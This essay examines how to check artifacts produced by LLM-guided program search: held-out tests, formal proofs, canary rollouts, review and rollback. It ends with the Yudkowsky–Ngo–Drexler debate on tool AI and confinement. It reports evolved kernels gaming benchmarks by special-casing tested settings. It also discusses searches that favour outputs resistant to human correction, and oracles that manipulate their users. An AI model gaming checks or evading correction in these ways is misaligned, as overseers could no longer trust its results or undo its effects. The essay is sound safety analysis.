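Anvil does not guarantee that the decisions are good. In one experiment, the evolved rule for moving computing jobs between cloud regions in search of cheap machines beat a hand-written rule in only four of six scenarios. Vulcan's cache rules came first in two of 32 set-ups and among the top three in 13. A guarantee that a program will stop also does not ensure that it runs quickly, and the cache rules took on average 13.4 times as long to run as the simplest standard rule. The search had scored them on how often the cache held the requested item, with a time limit on each test, so slowness within that limit did not affect the score.

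The parcel firm's delivery rule would easily fit the RANK form. It could satisfy all of Anvil's guarantees and still schedule the edge of town last every day.

An interface can also be too narrow for the search to find anything useful. Dwivedula and colleagues tested this with LRU, a standard rule that discards whatever has gone unused the longest. They used LRU to select eight items and an evolved function to choose which of the eight to discard. None of the evolved functions had memory bugs or similar faults. But the best one reduced cache misses by 0.05% to 7.76% compared with the simplest rule, while LRU alone reduced them by 0.04% to 7.53%.

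Vulcan's own restrictions cost much less. When jobs stayed in one region, its rule saved $2.81 more per job than the best rule from an unrestricted search. With several regions, it saved about 7% less. In the multi-region case, one function decides whether to move a job before a second compares the destinations, so the decision to move can't take into account that one region looks especially good.

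### Tests the search can't anticipate

The next safeguard is a held-out test of the search's winner. Gallego draws six rules for such tests from the kernels that failed to transfer. The first is to check the task description for leaks, such as those in three of his own tasks. The second is to avoid settings that a model can guess. One model wrote special code for a standard digital-signature size that nobody had mentioned. Problem sizes of 192 and 1,536 worked better as tests because the models had guessed powers of two. Unusual data and code paths that the search never ran are also hard to prepare for.

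Written prohibitions don't help much, according to Gallego's third rule. One task description forbade programs from fixing certain settings in advance. The winning program read the setting while it ran, which was allowed, but then branched to special code for the value used in the test. Gallego's fourth rule recommends a quick automatic scan for such branches. The scan would have flagged every program that explicitly singled out a setting, but it would have missed the program that fell to about a third of its original speed, because that program contained no new branch.

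The fifth rule is to measure both correctness and performance on the held-out case. Eight of the nine programs that favored the tested settings still gave correct answers on the held-out case, but ran slower than the program the search had started from. The last rule is to report why each program failed, since a failure rate alone mixes exploits with harmless cases. Engineers also have to avoid choosing among winning programs by their held-out results, because that makes the held-out case part of the search.

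Engineers can search for the cases that will cause trouble instead of guessing them. Karimi, Rouhana and colleagues did this in *Robust Heuristic Algorithm Design with LLMs* (2025) for a rule that Microsoft uses to route data through its network. The rule sends small flows along the shortest path and calculates the best routes only for large ones. It works badly when a few large flows share a bottleneck with many small ones, because the small flows have already taken the capacity.

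Robusta begins with an analyzer that computes the inputs on which the original rule falls furthest short of the best possible routing. A language model receives these bad cases with suggestions for fixing them, and the search evolves a separate rule for each type of bad case. The researchers then tested the new rules on 1,500 bad cases that were kept out of the search. The largest shortfall was 0.5% of the original rule's, compared with 14% for a rule evolved with FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor.

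Those figures probably overstate how well the new rules perform. The analyzer needs a mathematical model of the rule it examines, and the language models couldn't produce one for the rules they wrote. All the bad cases were therefore ones where the original rule did badly, and the new rules may have weaknesses of their own. On a network with almost ten times as many nodes, an evolved rule's worst result was still 27% short of the best possible, compared with 46% for the original.

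*RAISE* (Liu, Figalli and colleagues, 2026) updates its difficult test cases during the search. Every five rounds, a separate search looks for inputs that resemble the training data but make the current best rule perform badly. The method adds these inputs to the test set and rescores all the candidates. One task was to pack items of varying sizes into as few bins as possible, placing each item as it arrived. *Waste* is the number of bins used beyond the theoretical minimum, as a share of that minimum.

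| Rule | Average waste on item sizes unlike the training data |
|---|---|
| Evolved without the search for bad cases | 3.60% |
| Best Fit, a classical rule that uses the fullest bin with room | about 2.1% |
| Evolved with the search for bad cases | 1.95% |

When evolution ran without the harder tests, it produced a rule that performed worse than the classical rule, Best Fit, under new conditions. Adding those tests led to a rule slightly better than Best Fit, though Best Fit still performed better on most of the smallest problems.

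A search for bad cases looks for inputs on which the score is poor. It might show the parcel firm that its rule makes vans drive far too many kilometers in the week before Christmas, but it can't find the mornings when vans crowd the school until someone adds a count of passing vans to the evaluator.

### What a proof covers

In *formal verification*, engineers write a specification, which is a mathematical statement of what a program must do, and software checks a proof that the program meets it. Such a proof can cover all cases, including those that tests miss. The program can still fail if the specification is flawed or an assumption behind the proof is false.

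Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in three research systems that came with such proofs. Each system makes several computers act as one. In more than eight months, the researchers found no bugs in the protocols that the proofs covered, although mature systems without proofs have many bugs of that kind. They did find 16 bugs elsewhere:

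| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary code connecting the verified part to networks and disks | 11 | A server crashed when a client's message arrived in pieces |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool could accept an incorrect program |
| Specifications | 2 | A specification failed to rule out carrying out the same request twice |

Another system's proof was valid but assumed that the network would never deliver a message twice. The system sent its messages by a method that allows duplicates, so an old update could arrive again and overwrite a newer one.

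Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit that mainly tests the connecting code and the assumptions, and it detected 13 of the 16 bugs found in three prototypes. These bugs don't give a general failure rate, but they do show where to look for failures. Evolved kernels have a similar weak point. In Oliaro and colleagues' experiments, most of the kernels that failed inside working AI models had conflicted with the surrounding software.

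A proof that an edited circuit computes the same function as the old one needs only a description of its inputs and outputs, but a proof about vans at a school also needs a description of the town. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes proofs of this more ambitious kind for AI systems. The approach combines a *world model*, which predicts the effects of the system's outputs, a *safety specification*, which defines the acceptable effects, and a *verifier*, which proves that the system stays within them or puts an upper limit on the probability that it won't.

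An evaluator's model is also a world model, but it only has to represent what is needed to compute the score. Dalrymple and colleagues require their world model to cover all future effects relevant to the safety specification. If the parcel firm's specification were that no more than ten vans an hour pass any school, the world model would have to predict when each van reaches each street, including on days with roadworks.

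They also want the guarantee to reflect the chance that the world model is wrong. If that chance is at most ε in each of n steps, a system that provably meets its specification in the model will meet it in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If the parcel firm's traffic model has a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong on any day, the chance that the guarantee applies for a whole year is only about 69%. If the daily chance of error is one in 10,000, it is about 96%.

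The software engineer Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular testing tool, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that proving a system safe within a world model only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model matches the world. He would rather people spent the time working out directly what could go wrong. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson notes that engineers verified software on the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars, but the proof covered only the program's internal logic. He cites an analysis in which software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk.

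Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They also argue that if an AI system can plan well enough to endanger humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. A commenter on Dickson's post adds that advocates often have narrower guarantees in mind, such as a DNA synthesizer that provably can't make certain pathogens.

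Narrow guarantees are realistic for many evolved artifacts, as Anvil shows, but the critics have the stronger case on unforeseen side effects. A firm that can write down a limit on vans near schools has already noticed the problem and could add the limit to the score. A proof would then give extra assurance that no list of orders breaks the limit. The argument that dangerous planners imply good world models doesn't help here, because a search can find an excellent delivery rule without any model of what happens at the school.

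The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) took up the broader idea in 2024, hoping to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through a verifiable "gatekeeper". In an update to its *Safeguarded AI programme thesis*, the agency says its thinking has since changed, and mentions the pace of AI progress.

### Staged rollout, monitoring and rollback

In a *staged rollout*, engineers first install a new version on a small share of machines, known as canaries, and compare them with the rest. If errors, delays and other measurements stay within set limits, they install it on more machines in stages. If a measurement crosses its limit, they restore the old version, often automatically. A fault that quickly shows up in these measurements therefore affects only the first group.

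In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a routine data file to Windows computers running its software, and about 8.5 million of them crashed. The company released new versions of its main software in stages, but it sent data files like this one to everyone at once. The file used 21 input values where the software supplied only 20, and a bug in the company's automatic check let it through. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but that didn't repair the computers that had already crashed, and technicians had to fix many of them by hand. The company later introduced staged releases for these files.

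A canary group can easily miss a rare fault. Suppose the parcel firm tries its new rule in ten vans for ten days, and the rule causes a serious error once in 10,000 van-days on average. The chance of seeing the error during the trial is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1%

Once 1,000 vans use the rule, the error will happen about every ten days.

Some effects appear only at full scale. A thousand vans might clog the street by the school even though ten won't, and a service that seems healthy on a few servers can be vulnerable to a metastable failure when the whole fleet is near capacity. Other effects take longer than the trial to appear. Customers tired of late deliveries may need months to switch to parcel lockers. Dalrymple and colleagues give a similar example with self-driving cars, whose record over a million safe miles could stop being a good guide if other drivers get used to the cars and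 start driving more aggressively around them.

Quality can decline for weeks even at a company that uses canaries, as it did at Anthropic in August and September 2025. According to the company's postmortem, three overlapping bugs made its Claude models give worse answers. The first appeared on August 5 and sent 0.8% of requests for one model to the wrong kind of server. A routine change on August 29 increased the number of misrouted requests, and in the worst hour, on August 31, the bug affected 16% of requests for that model. Anthropic began rolling out a fix on September 4.

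Anthropic's tests didn't pick up the decline users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The bugs also had different symptoms on different hardware, which made the reports confusing, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to the affected conversations. One bug was in a fast, approximate method for finding the most likely next words. The method sometimes gave completely wrong results, depending on how many requests the server was handling together. Anthropic switched to the exact method and accepted a small loss of efficiency. An evolved kernel with a silent error could behave similarly.

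Both failures came from conventional software changes rather than from artifacts selected by search. They are useful comparisons because evolved artifacts are released and monitored through the same kinds of systems.

Complaints from Anthropic's users helped the engineers find the bugs. The families at the school aren't customers of the parcel firm, so it has no comparable way of hearing from them. To learn about harm to outsiders, a company has to give them somewhere to report it, and someone has to compare the reports with the dates of software changes.

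### Human review

People who read the code can notice things that no test measures. For example, they can see that Google's formula for assigning jobs to machines has no term for keeping machines empty, even if its scores do well in every test.

Evolved code has often been short enough for people to understand. In *Barbarians at the Gate*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) used an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve on several computing problems, such as job scheduling and load balancing. They could readily understand all the solutions and identify the main ideas because the search had changed only a small core of each program. They expect future searches to change several components at once and consider keeping that code readable an open problem.

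Readable code can still contain faults that reviewers miss. A reviewer would have had to recalculate the slightly wrong constant in one of Gallego's kernels to notice the error. A reviewer of the delivery rule cannot tell from its formula which streets the vans will use, and would need a map and a reason to look for the school on it.

The number of artifacts is a bigger problem. The 32 cache rules that Dwivedula and colleagues evolved cost $272 in language model fees, or $8.50 each. An hour of an engineer's time to review each rule would cost far more. A company that evolves a new rule for every customer or type of machine will soon have more rules than its engineers can read, and Dwivedula and colleagues consider manual review impractical at that scale.

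Narrow interfaces make the reviewer's job easier. All 32 cache rules used the same 74-line template, so a reviewer knows what each rule can read and what its output does. The two examples Dwivedula and colleagues describe in detail were 29 and 50 lines long. Engineers could check the template thoroughly once, then read only the rules that behave unusually or handle the most important work. This would keep the amount of review manageable, but some rules would go into use unread.

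### What people can undo

Artifacts differ greatly in how easily people can withdraw them, and in what remains afterward.

| Artifact | How to undo it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Rule for placing jobs | Restore the old rule | Jobs already placed, and work that depends on the recovered capacity |
| Kernel | Switch back to the standard version | Results already computed, including any model trained with it |
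| Database compaction rules | Restore the old rules | Files already merged, until the database rewrites them |
| Demand forecast | Return to the old forecast | Stock already bought |
| Agent with tools | Stop it and restore an earlier version | Messages sent, purchases made and files changed |
| Circuit in a chip | Avoid it in software, or replace the chip | The flaw in every chip already made |

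For the first few artifacts, the main requirement is that the old version still works. A company has to keep it compatible with newer software and hold enough spare capacity to run it. Without that capacity, engineers may hesitate to withdraw a rule they have good reason to distrust.

Replacing a faulty kernel may not undo the damage from an undetected error. If the kernel had slightly corrupted a training run, engineers could restore the old kernel in minutes, but they might still have to retrain the model and would have to find every product that used it. An agent with access to email or payments can also have effects that no software update can reverse.

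Almost all the checking of a circuit has to happen before manufacture. Intel set aside $475 million to deal with Pentium processors that sometimes divided numbers incorrectly, after users learned of the flaw in 1994. That was a conventional design error, and chip makers have since relied more on formal verification, which proves mathematically that a design meets its specification. This works well for small arithmetic circuits because engineers can specify exactly what they should compute. The proofs don't cover heat, wear or power consumption, so engineers have to measure those on test chips before a full production run.

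## Does external search answer the argument that powerful plans are dangerous?

Interface limits, tests and rollback suit kernels and scheduling rules, but researchers who worry about goal-directed AI have much harder tasks in mind, such as designing organisms or machines that no human team could. Some of them argue that a plan powerful enough to do this is dangerous in itself, whoever carries it out. If so, moving the search outside the AI model doesn't remove the danger, because an external search can find such a plan too.

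External search is a good answer to the argument that powerful plans are dangerous when the search is for a proof or a scheduling rule. It is a much weaker answer when the thing found can spread by itself, or when the evaluator's model includes the people who would be affected by the result.

### Why a plan could be dangerous in itself

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, made the argument in an online discussion with the AI researcher Richard Ngo in September 2021. They disagreed about which tasks an AI system could do safely. Yudkowsky was thinking of a *pivotal act*, a feat powerful enough to stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. He agreed that AI systems already beat people at many tasks without being able to take over the world, so his argument isn't about delivery rules.

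Yudkowsky described the dangerous thing as a search over inputs. One function computes the result of each input, another scores that result, and the search returns an input with a high score. AlphaEvolve also works this way, since its evaluator runs each program and scores what happens. External search therefore has the structure that worries Yudkowsky, and any gain in safety has to come from what the evaluator covers and what the artifact can do.

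Yudkowsky imagined a time machine that outputs whatever will lead to the most paperclips, to show that the danger doesn't require a mind. The machine has no thoughts or wishes, but if machines that kill its programmers would lead to more paperclips, it will output the instructions for building them. Such a plan would work because of how the world is, so any strong enough search could find it.

Ngo asked whether it would help if the system only wrote plans for people to read. Yudkowsky replied that a dangerous DNA sequence is just as dangerous if a person retypes it into an email to the laboratory. Ngo then suggested a planner that works only on hypothetical situations. Yudkowsky granted that such a planner could exist and might be somewhat safer. But he said somebody could describe the real world to it as a hypothetical, which would make it dangerous without any internal change.

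Ngo also hoped that short, general plans would leave less room for harm. Yudkowsky answered that the danger depends on how hard the plan was to find. A one-line program that prints an instruction to save the world is safe but useless. A plan that works has to deal correctly with many complicated facts, and it could be very dangerous if the search aimed at slightly the wrong outcome. In *What’s Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a speaker called John also thinks the problem lies in the difficulty of the search, and that people mistakenly look for it in the AI that makes decisions.

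The paperclip example is persuasive largely because more resources always allow more paperclips. The opposing argument starts from the fact that many useful tasks have a point beyond which more resources don't help.

### Tools, oracles and bounded services

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had proposed a safer kind of AI about ten years earlier. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* recounts his example, Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he can but has no goal of its own. In his definitions, quoted in *Tools versus agents*, a *tool* and an *agent* both calculate which action would most increase some quantity. The tool then explains the result to its user, while the agent carries out the action. Asked to prevent human suffering, either might come up with killing everyone or curing all diseases. A person using the tool can read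 both plans and reject the first.

Karnofsky also sketched tool AI as a short program. It goes through all possible actions, predicts and scores the outcome of each, keeps track of the best action so far, and reports it at the end. AlphaEvolve's loop is almost the same, except that a language model proposes the candidates. In this sense, external search is a working version of tool AI.

Yudkowsky raised several problems with the idea in his *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*. No program can check all possible actions, so most of the difficulty lies in coming up with good ones. Computer scientists worked for decades before they had a program that could solve any Rubik's Cube position in at most 20 moves. A tool that outdid humanity at such problems would have to do original research and write its own code. In an external search, much of that ability would have to be in the proposer, which the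 score doesn't evaluate.

People may also be unable to judge the answer. If a tool reports that a DNA sequence codes for a protein that cures cancer, a reader can't confirm this by looking at the sequence. Requiring answers that people understand can also lead to harm. In an example from a commenter named Viliam_Bur, a patient asks a tool for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool replies that death is certain and near, and the patient commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

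That failure can happen only if the score depends on how the user reacts to the report. AlphaEvolve's evaluators score the program, not the effect of showing it to an engineer. Eric Drexler explains more generally in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that a system optimized for final results will tend to manipulate the client's decision, while a system optimized for the results of an action, assuming the client takes it, need not. External search is the second, safer kind as long as the evaluator's model leaves out the people who decide whether to use the artifact.

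An *oracle* is an AI system that only answers questions. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen summarizes problems that the philosopher Nick Bostrom found with oracles. People can check some answers with little effort, but an oracle might steer its users toward easy questions, or change the world to make it more predictable. Even a safe oracle can give dangerous answers to people who want to misuse them.

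Google Maps has effects that no user approves. Each driver accepts or rejects a single route, but together the drivers change the traffic, and Branwen notes that routes chosen to suit each driver can make an area worse for everyone. Under Karnofsky's human check, a person reviews one suggestion at a time and so misses harm that appears only when thousands of people follow the suggestions.

Drexler offers a fuller alternative to the single powerful agent. He describes advanced AI as a large collection of services, each of which performs a bounded task with limited time and resources. He argues that designing a system for a bounded task is itself a bounded task, so AI can improve AI without anyone creating an open-ended goal. He also thinks stronger optimization makes components more focused, because any computing spent on something else, such as planning for world domination, lowers their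 score.

Searches for fast kernels fit this description, because a kernel that did anything extra would run more slowly and lose to faster ones. But the argument concerns what a component computes, not what its output does in the world. A search for a new microbe could stay entirely on task and still return a disastrous one. Drexler expects less off-task planning to leave less room for perverse plans, but he also warns that systems can cause enormous problems by giving people what they think they want.

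He has since restated the case in *The Resource Frame* (revised January 2026). He accepts the argument that a system with long-term goals would seek resources and protect itself, but stresses that it applies only to systems that act on such goals. He argues that AI-written plans are information that people can use or discard. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* describes how this might work. Several AI systems propose and criticize plans, people choose among them, and other systems carry out parts of the chosen plan with fixed budgets and limited authority. Systems that must finish a task on time and within budget do better by using fewer resources.

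Drexler thinks the burden of proof favors him because his opponents must show that every sufficiently capable AI becomes a dangerous agent, while he needs to show only that some designs don't. But Yudkowsky had made a weaker claim. He told Ngo that almost nothing is true of every possible design, and that the first powerful systems people manage to build will probably work in the easier, more dangerous ways. Showing that a safe design is possible doesn't refute that. Treating plans as information also protects people only if they can recognize a bad plan.

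### The defense of external search, premise by premise

Those who trust external search can put their case as four premises:

1. The search optimizes only the score.
2. The score depends only on the evaluator's model.
3. The search therefore doesn't aim at any effect outside that model.
4. Effects that nothing aims at are unlikely to be extreme.

The loop selects by score alone, but the proposer may bring aims or habits of its own, and selection won't remove them if they don't lower the score. In a discussion with Ngo, Yudkowsky imagined a similar design, an AI mathematician with an opaque component that recognizes patterns and an outer framework that directs the search, as in the game-playing program AlphaZero. He thought it might plausibly prove theorems beyond human ability without being agentic, but warned that separating out the search is "not a general formula for safe things."

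Yudkowsky imagined a component that had memorized shallow patterns in proofs. AlphaEvolve's proposer is a general language model that contains a great deal of information about people, so his concession only partly applies to it. The best response is to restrict the interface, because a language model can do little through a formula that takes four numbers and returns one, whatever goals it might have.

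The premise about the evaluator's model holds for tests on recorded data, such as last year's orders, but it gives much less protection in tests on live customers, where a rule could score well by misleading them.

Almost by definition, a search can't aim at something its evaluator leaves out, but a very good model of the world leaves little out. An evaluator's model is a hypothetical situation, like the ones Ngo wanted to give his planner. If the model closely matches the real world, a threat or deception that works in the model will also work outside it, and the search will select it if it raises the score.

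Defenders can reply that people can measure harm inside the model and subtract it from the score. This works for harms that somebody has thought of and measured well. Suppose the parcel firm adds parents to its simulator and penalizes each complaint about vans near a school. The search might then send the vans past schools where parents rarely complain, so the firm would do better to penalize vans near schools directly.

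Whether an effect is extreme depends on what the artifact can do and on how strongly the search selects. In the earlier model of independent candidates, choosing the best of 1,000 delivery rules sent about three more vans a day past the school, a shift of 0.32 standard deviations. Suppose a search chose among 1,000 economic policies for a country of 100 million people, and the score had the same weak correlation with a rise in poverty, which it didn't measure. If the policies' effects on the poverty rate had a standard deviation of two percentage points, the same shift would put about 640,000 more people into poverty.

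Some side effects, like the traffic on the closed school street, are not the goal of any search, so no search will look for ways around a safeguard against them. People can correct these effects one at a time, if they notice them and still have the means to act. A search loses this advantage when its evaluator's model includes the people making the corrections.

### Three cases

Suppose people choose a theorem, a search looks for a proof, and a small program checks every step by the rules of logic. The program's model contains no people, money or machines, and a proof only has to pass the check. A stronger search would find harder proofs, but nothing in the check would make it favor proofs that also affected the world.

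The defense holds almost completely here, because the remaining risks are modest. The search might exploit a bug in the checker and return a false proof, or a true theorem might help someone break a code. People can reduce the first risk by using another checker and the second by choosing carefully which theorems to prove.

It also holds well for a data center rule like Google's, which only ranks machines that can run the job. The rule could have side effects on delays or power use, but its benefit is limited. If 5% of a company's capacity is stranded, no rule can recover more than 5%. Searching harder brings the rule closer to that limit but doesn't give it any new way to act.

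Now suppose the company broadens the project step by step. It adds customers' demand to the simulator and lets the artifact set prices. Then it adds suppliers and lets the artifact buy machines. Finally it adds competitors and regulators and lets the artifact write to them. The score can stay the same throughout, say profit from the data center, but the ways to raise it now include overcharging customers, misleading a supplier and putting off an inspection.

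The defense is weakest for artifacts that act on a large scale and are hard to withdraw. For example, a company might want a microbe to break down plastic in the ocean. Its simulator would model currents, food chains and drifting waste, and would score each design by how much plastic disappears in ten years. High scorers would multiply quickly, live in many conditions and digest many kinds of plastic. If such a microbe got ashore, it might attack water pipes, cables and medical equipment, none of which appear in the simulator. The search would have selected the traits that make this harm large, even though it didn't aim at the harm, and the company couldn't reverse the release by restoring an old version.

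A national economic policy can go wrong even if the simulator is accurate. Suppose the simulator includes voters and a parliament that may repeal the policy, and scores each policy by average income after ten years. One policy would raise the score by 10 points but has a 50% chance of early repeal, which would cancel the gain. Another would raise it by 8 points, but it weakens the parliament so much that the chance of repeal is 5%.

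| Policy | Gain if it stays in force | Chance of repeal | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to repeal | 10 | 50% | 5.0 |
| Hard to repeal | 8 | 5% | 7.6 |

The search picks the policy that is harder to repeal, although nobody asked for that and no part of the loop has the goal of keeping the policy in force. This is a realistic version of Yudkowsky's time machine example. When the evaluator's model includes people who might correct the artifact, and their corrections lower the score, the search favors artifacts that are harder to correct. A microbe simulator that included efforts to kill the microbe would cause the same problem.

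Ministers could still read the policy and reject it. They would easily notice if a one-page plan weakened parliament, but this would be much harder to spot in a thousand connected rules whose joint effect only the simulator can work out. Today's simulators are also far from this accurate, but that creates a different danger, because a strong search would exploit their errors and the policy would get its first real test when the country adopted it.

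| Artifact | What the evaluator's model covers | What the artifact can do | Does the defense hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | Rules of logic | Pass or fail a check | Almost completely |
| Scheduling rule | Jobs and machines | Rank suitable machines | Yes, apart from limited side effects |
| Ocean microbe | Currents, food chains and plastic | Reproduce and spread | No, because effects outside the model can be enormous |
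| Economic policy | Households, firms, voters and parliament | Change laws that bind everyone | No, because harmful methods inside the model can raise the score |

Widening the evaluator's model is sometimes an improvement. For example, a delivery firm's evaluator is better if it also counts vans near schools, and the firm's routing rule still only picks the next address. Widening the model becomes dangerous when it includes people's responses and the artifact has ways to exploit them.

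### What confinement costs

The company could regain control by designing its microbe to die without a nutrient that only the company supplies, but the microbe would then clean up much less of the ocean. Ngo and Yudkowsky faced a similar trade-off when they considered tasks that an AI system might do.

Yudkowsky's safest useful example was a system that only outputs proofs for a machine to check. He said that if such a proof could save the world, this would be the obvious line of research, though he still didn't know how to build the system safely. He considered science more dangerous than proof because people have to understand and judge the results, the system has to form hypotheses about the real world, and it may have to plan experiments by predicting their consequences. Analyzing data that the system had no part in producing, such as old results from a particle collider, would fall somewhere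 between mathematics and active science.

Yudkowsky objected that he knew of no pivotal act these restricted systems could perform. Ngo had less drastic goals in mind. AI systems might help countries monitor each other's AI projects, or produce evidence of danger that persuades leaders to slow development. Ngo expected Yudkowsky to find these goals too weak. So the two disagree partly about how much help the world needs. External search can't settle that, because it can be very valuable for data centers and medicine and still fall short of what Yudkowsky thinks is necessary.

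They also disagreed about how far a system can get on a hard task without becoming dangerous. *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* starts from the point that AI systems have met several "grand challenges", including chess, with much less general ability than people had expected. Ngo suggested asking how much extra reward a system that designs tiny machines would get from modeling people, compared with getting better at engineering. In a search whose evaluator contains no people, modeling them would earn roughly no extra reward.

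Yudkowsky answered that evolution selected humans for toolmaking and outwitting rivals, not for building nuclear power plants, and that the ability to build them was a by-product. His answer has some force for a proposer, which may become more capable in general as developers train it to write better code, but little for a scheduling formula, which has no abilities beyond its arithmetic.

Even a safely confined system may not stay confined. Branwen argues that users will turn tools into agents because agents are more useful. If a human check takes up half the time of each trading decision, better software can at most double the speed of trading unless the firm drops the check. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, human choices at first improved the computers' play. By about 2007, these teams were increasingly losing because of the humans' mistakes.

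Branwen adds that agents can learn better than tools, because they can choose which data to collect and which experiments to run. *Tools want to become agents* makes a different argument for a similar conclusion. A tool that looks for the best way to use its owner's resources may include itself among them, so the best plan it finds may be to let the tool act.

Much software already acts without a person's approval. In his reply to Karnofsky, Yudkowsky gave the examples of cars adjusting their fuel mix and computers reassigning memory. Engineers could study Google's scheduling rule before installing it, so the search that found it was a tool in Karnofsky's sense, but nobody approves each ranking the rule produces. A company that evolves thousands of rules a month will be tempted to drop the one human check, before deployment, as well.

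Drexler agrees that speed favors direct AI control in trading and missile defense. He expects people to keep control of large strategic decisions, where the stakes are higher, there is less urgency and the criteria may be unclear. A system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, so leaders have little to gain by giving up the choice. Branwen's trading and chess examples are consistent with this view because both involve fast, repeated decisions, and they don't show that a government would let a search set its economic policy. But leaders who can't follow the reasoning behind a list of options may end up approving the one with the highest score.

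However, *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, notes that AI companies are deliberately building agents because customers want them, and argues that training AI systems for harder tasks makes them more driven. *Engineering the future*, from Keep The Future Human, treats confinement as a matter for policy and calls for institutions that would keep AI a human tool and block uncontrollable general systems.

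Drexler's most practical answer is to divide a dangerous task into bounded ones. In his example, an AI system told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. But medical research consists of many separate jobs, including modeling cells, developing techniques, running experiments and treating patients. Different AI systems could do these jobs, while doctors, regulators and patients still made their own decisions about the parts that affect people. An external search for a molecule that binds to a tumor protein would need no model of hospitals, budgets or laws.

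Someone or something still has to put the pieces together. If another search does that, and scores whole research programs by how many cancer cases they prevent, the argument that powerful plans are dangerous applies to those programs. If people do it, they can test each piece before relying on it. Doctors give a new drug to a few dozen volunteers before they give it to thousands of patients, so they have a chance to see harm that the molecule's score left out. But a small first trial isn't possible for a microbe that spreads by itself once it is in the sea.
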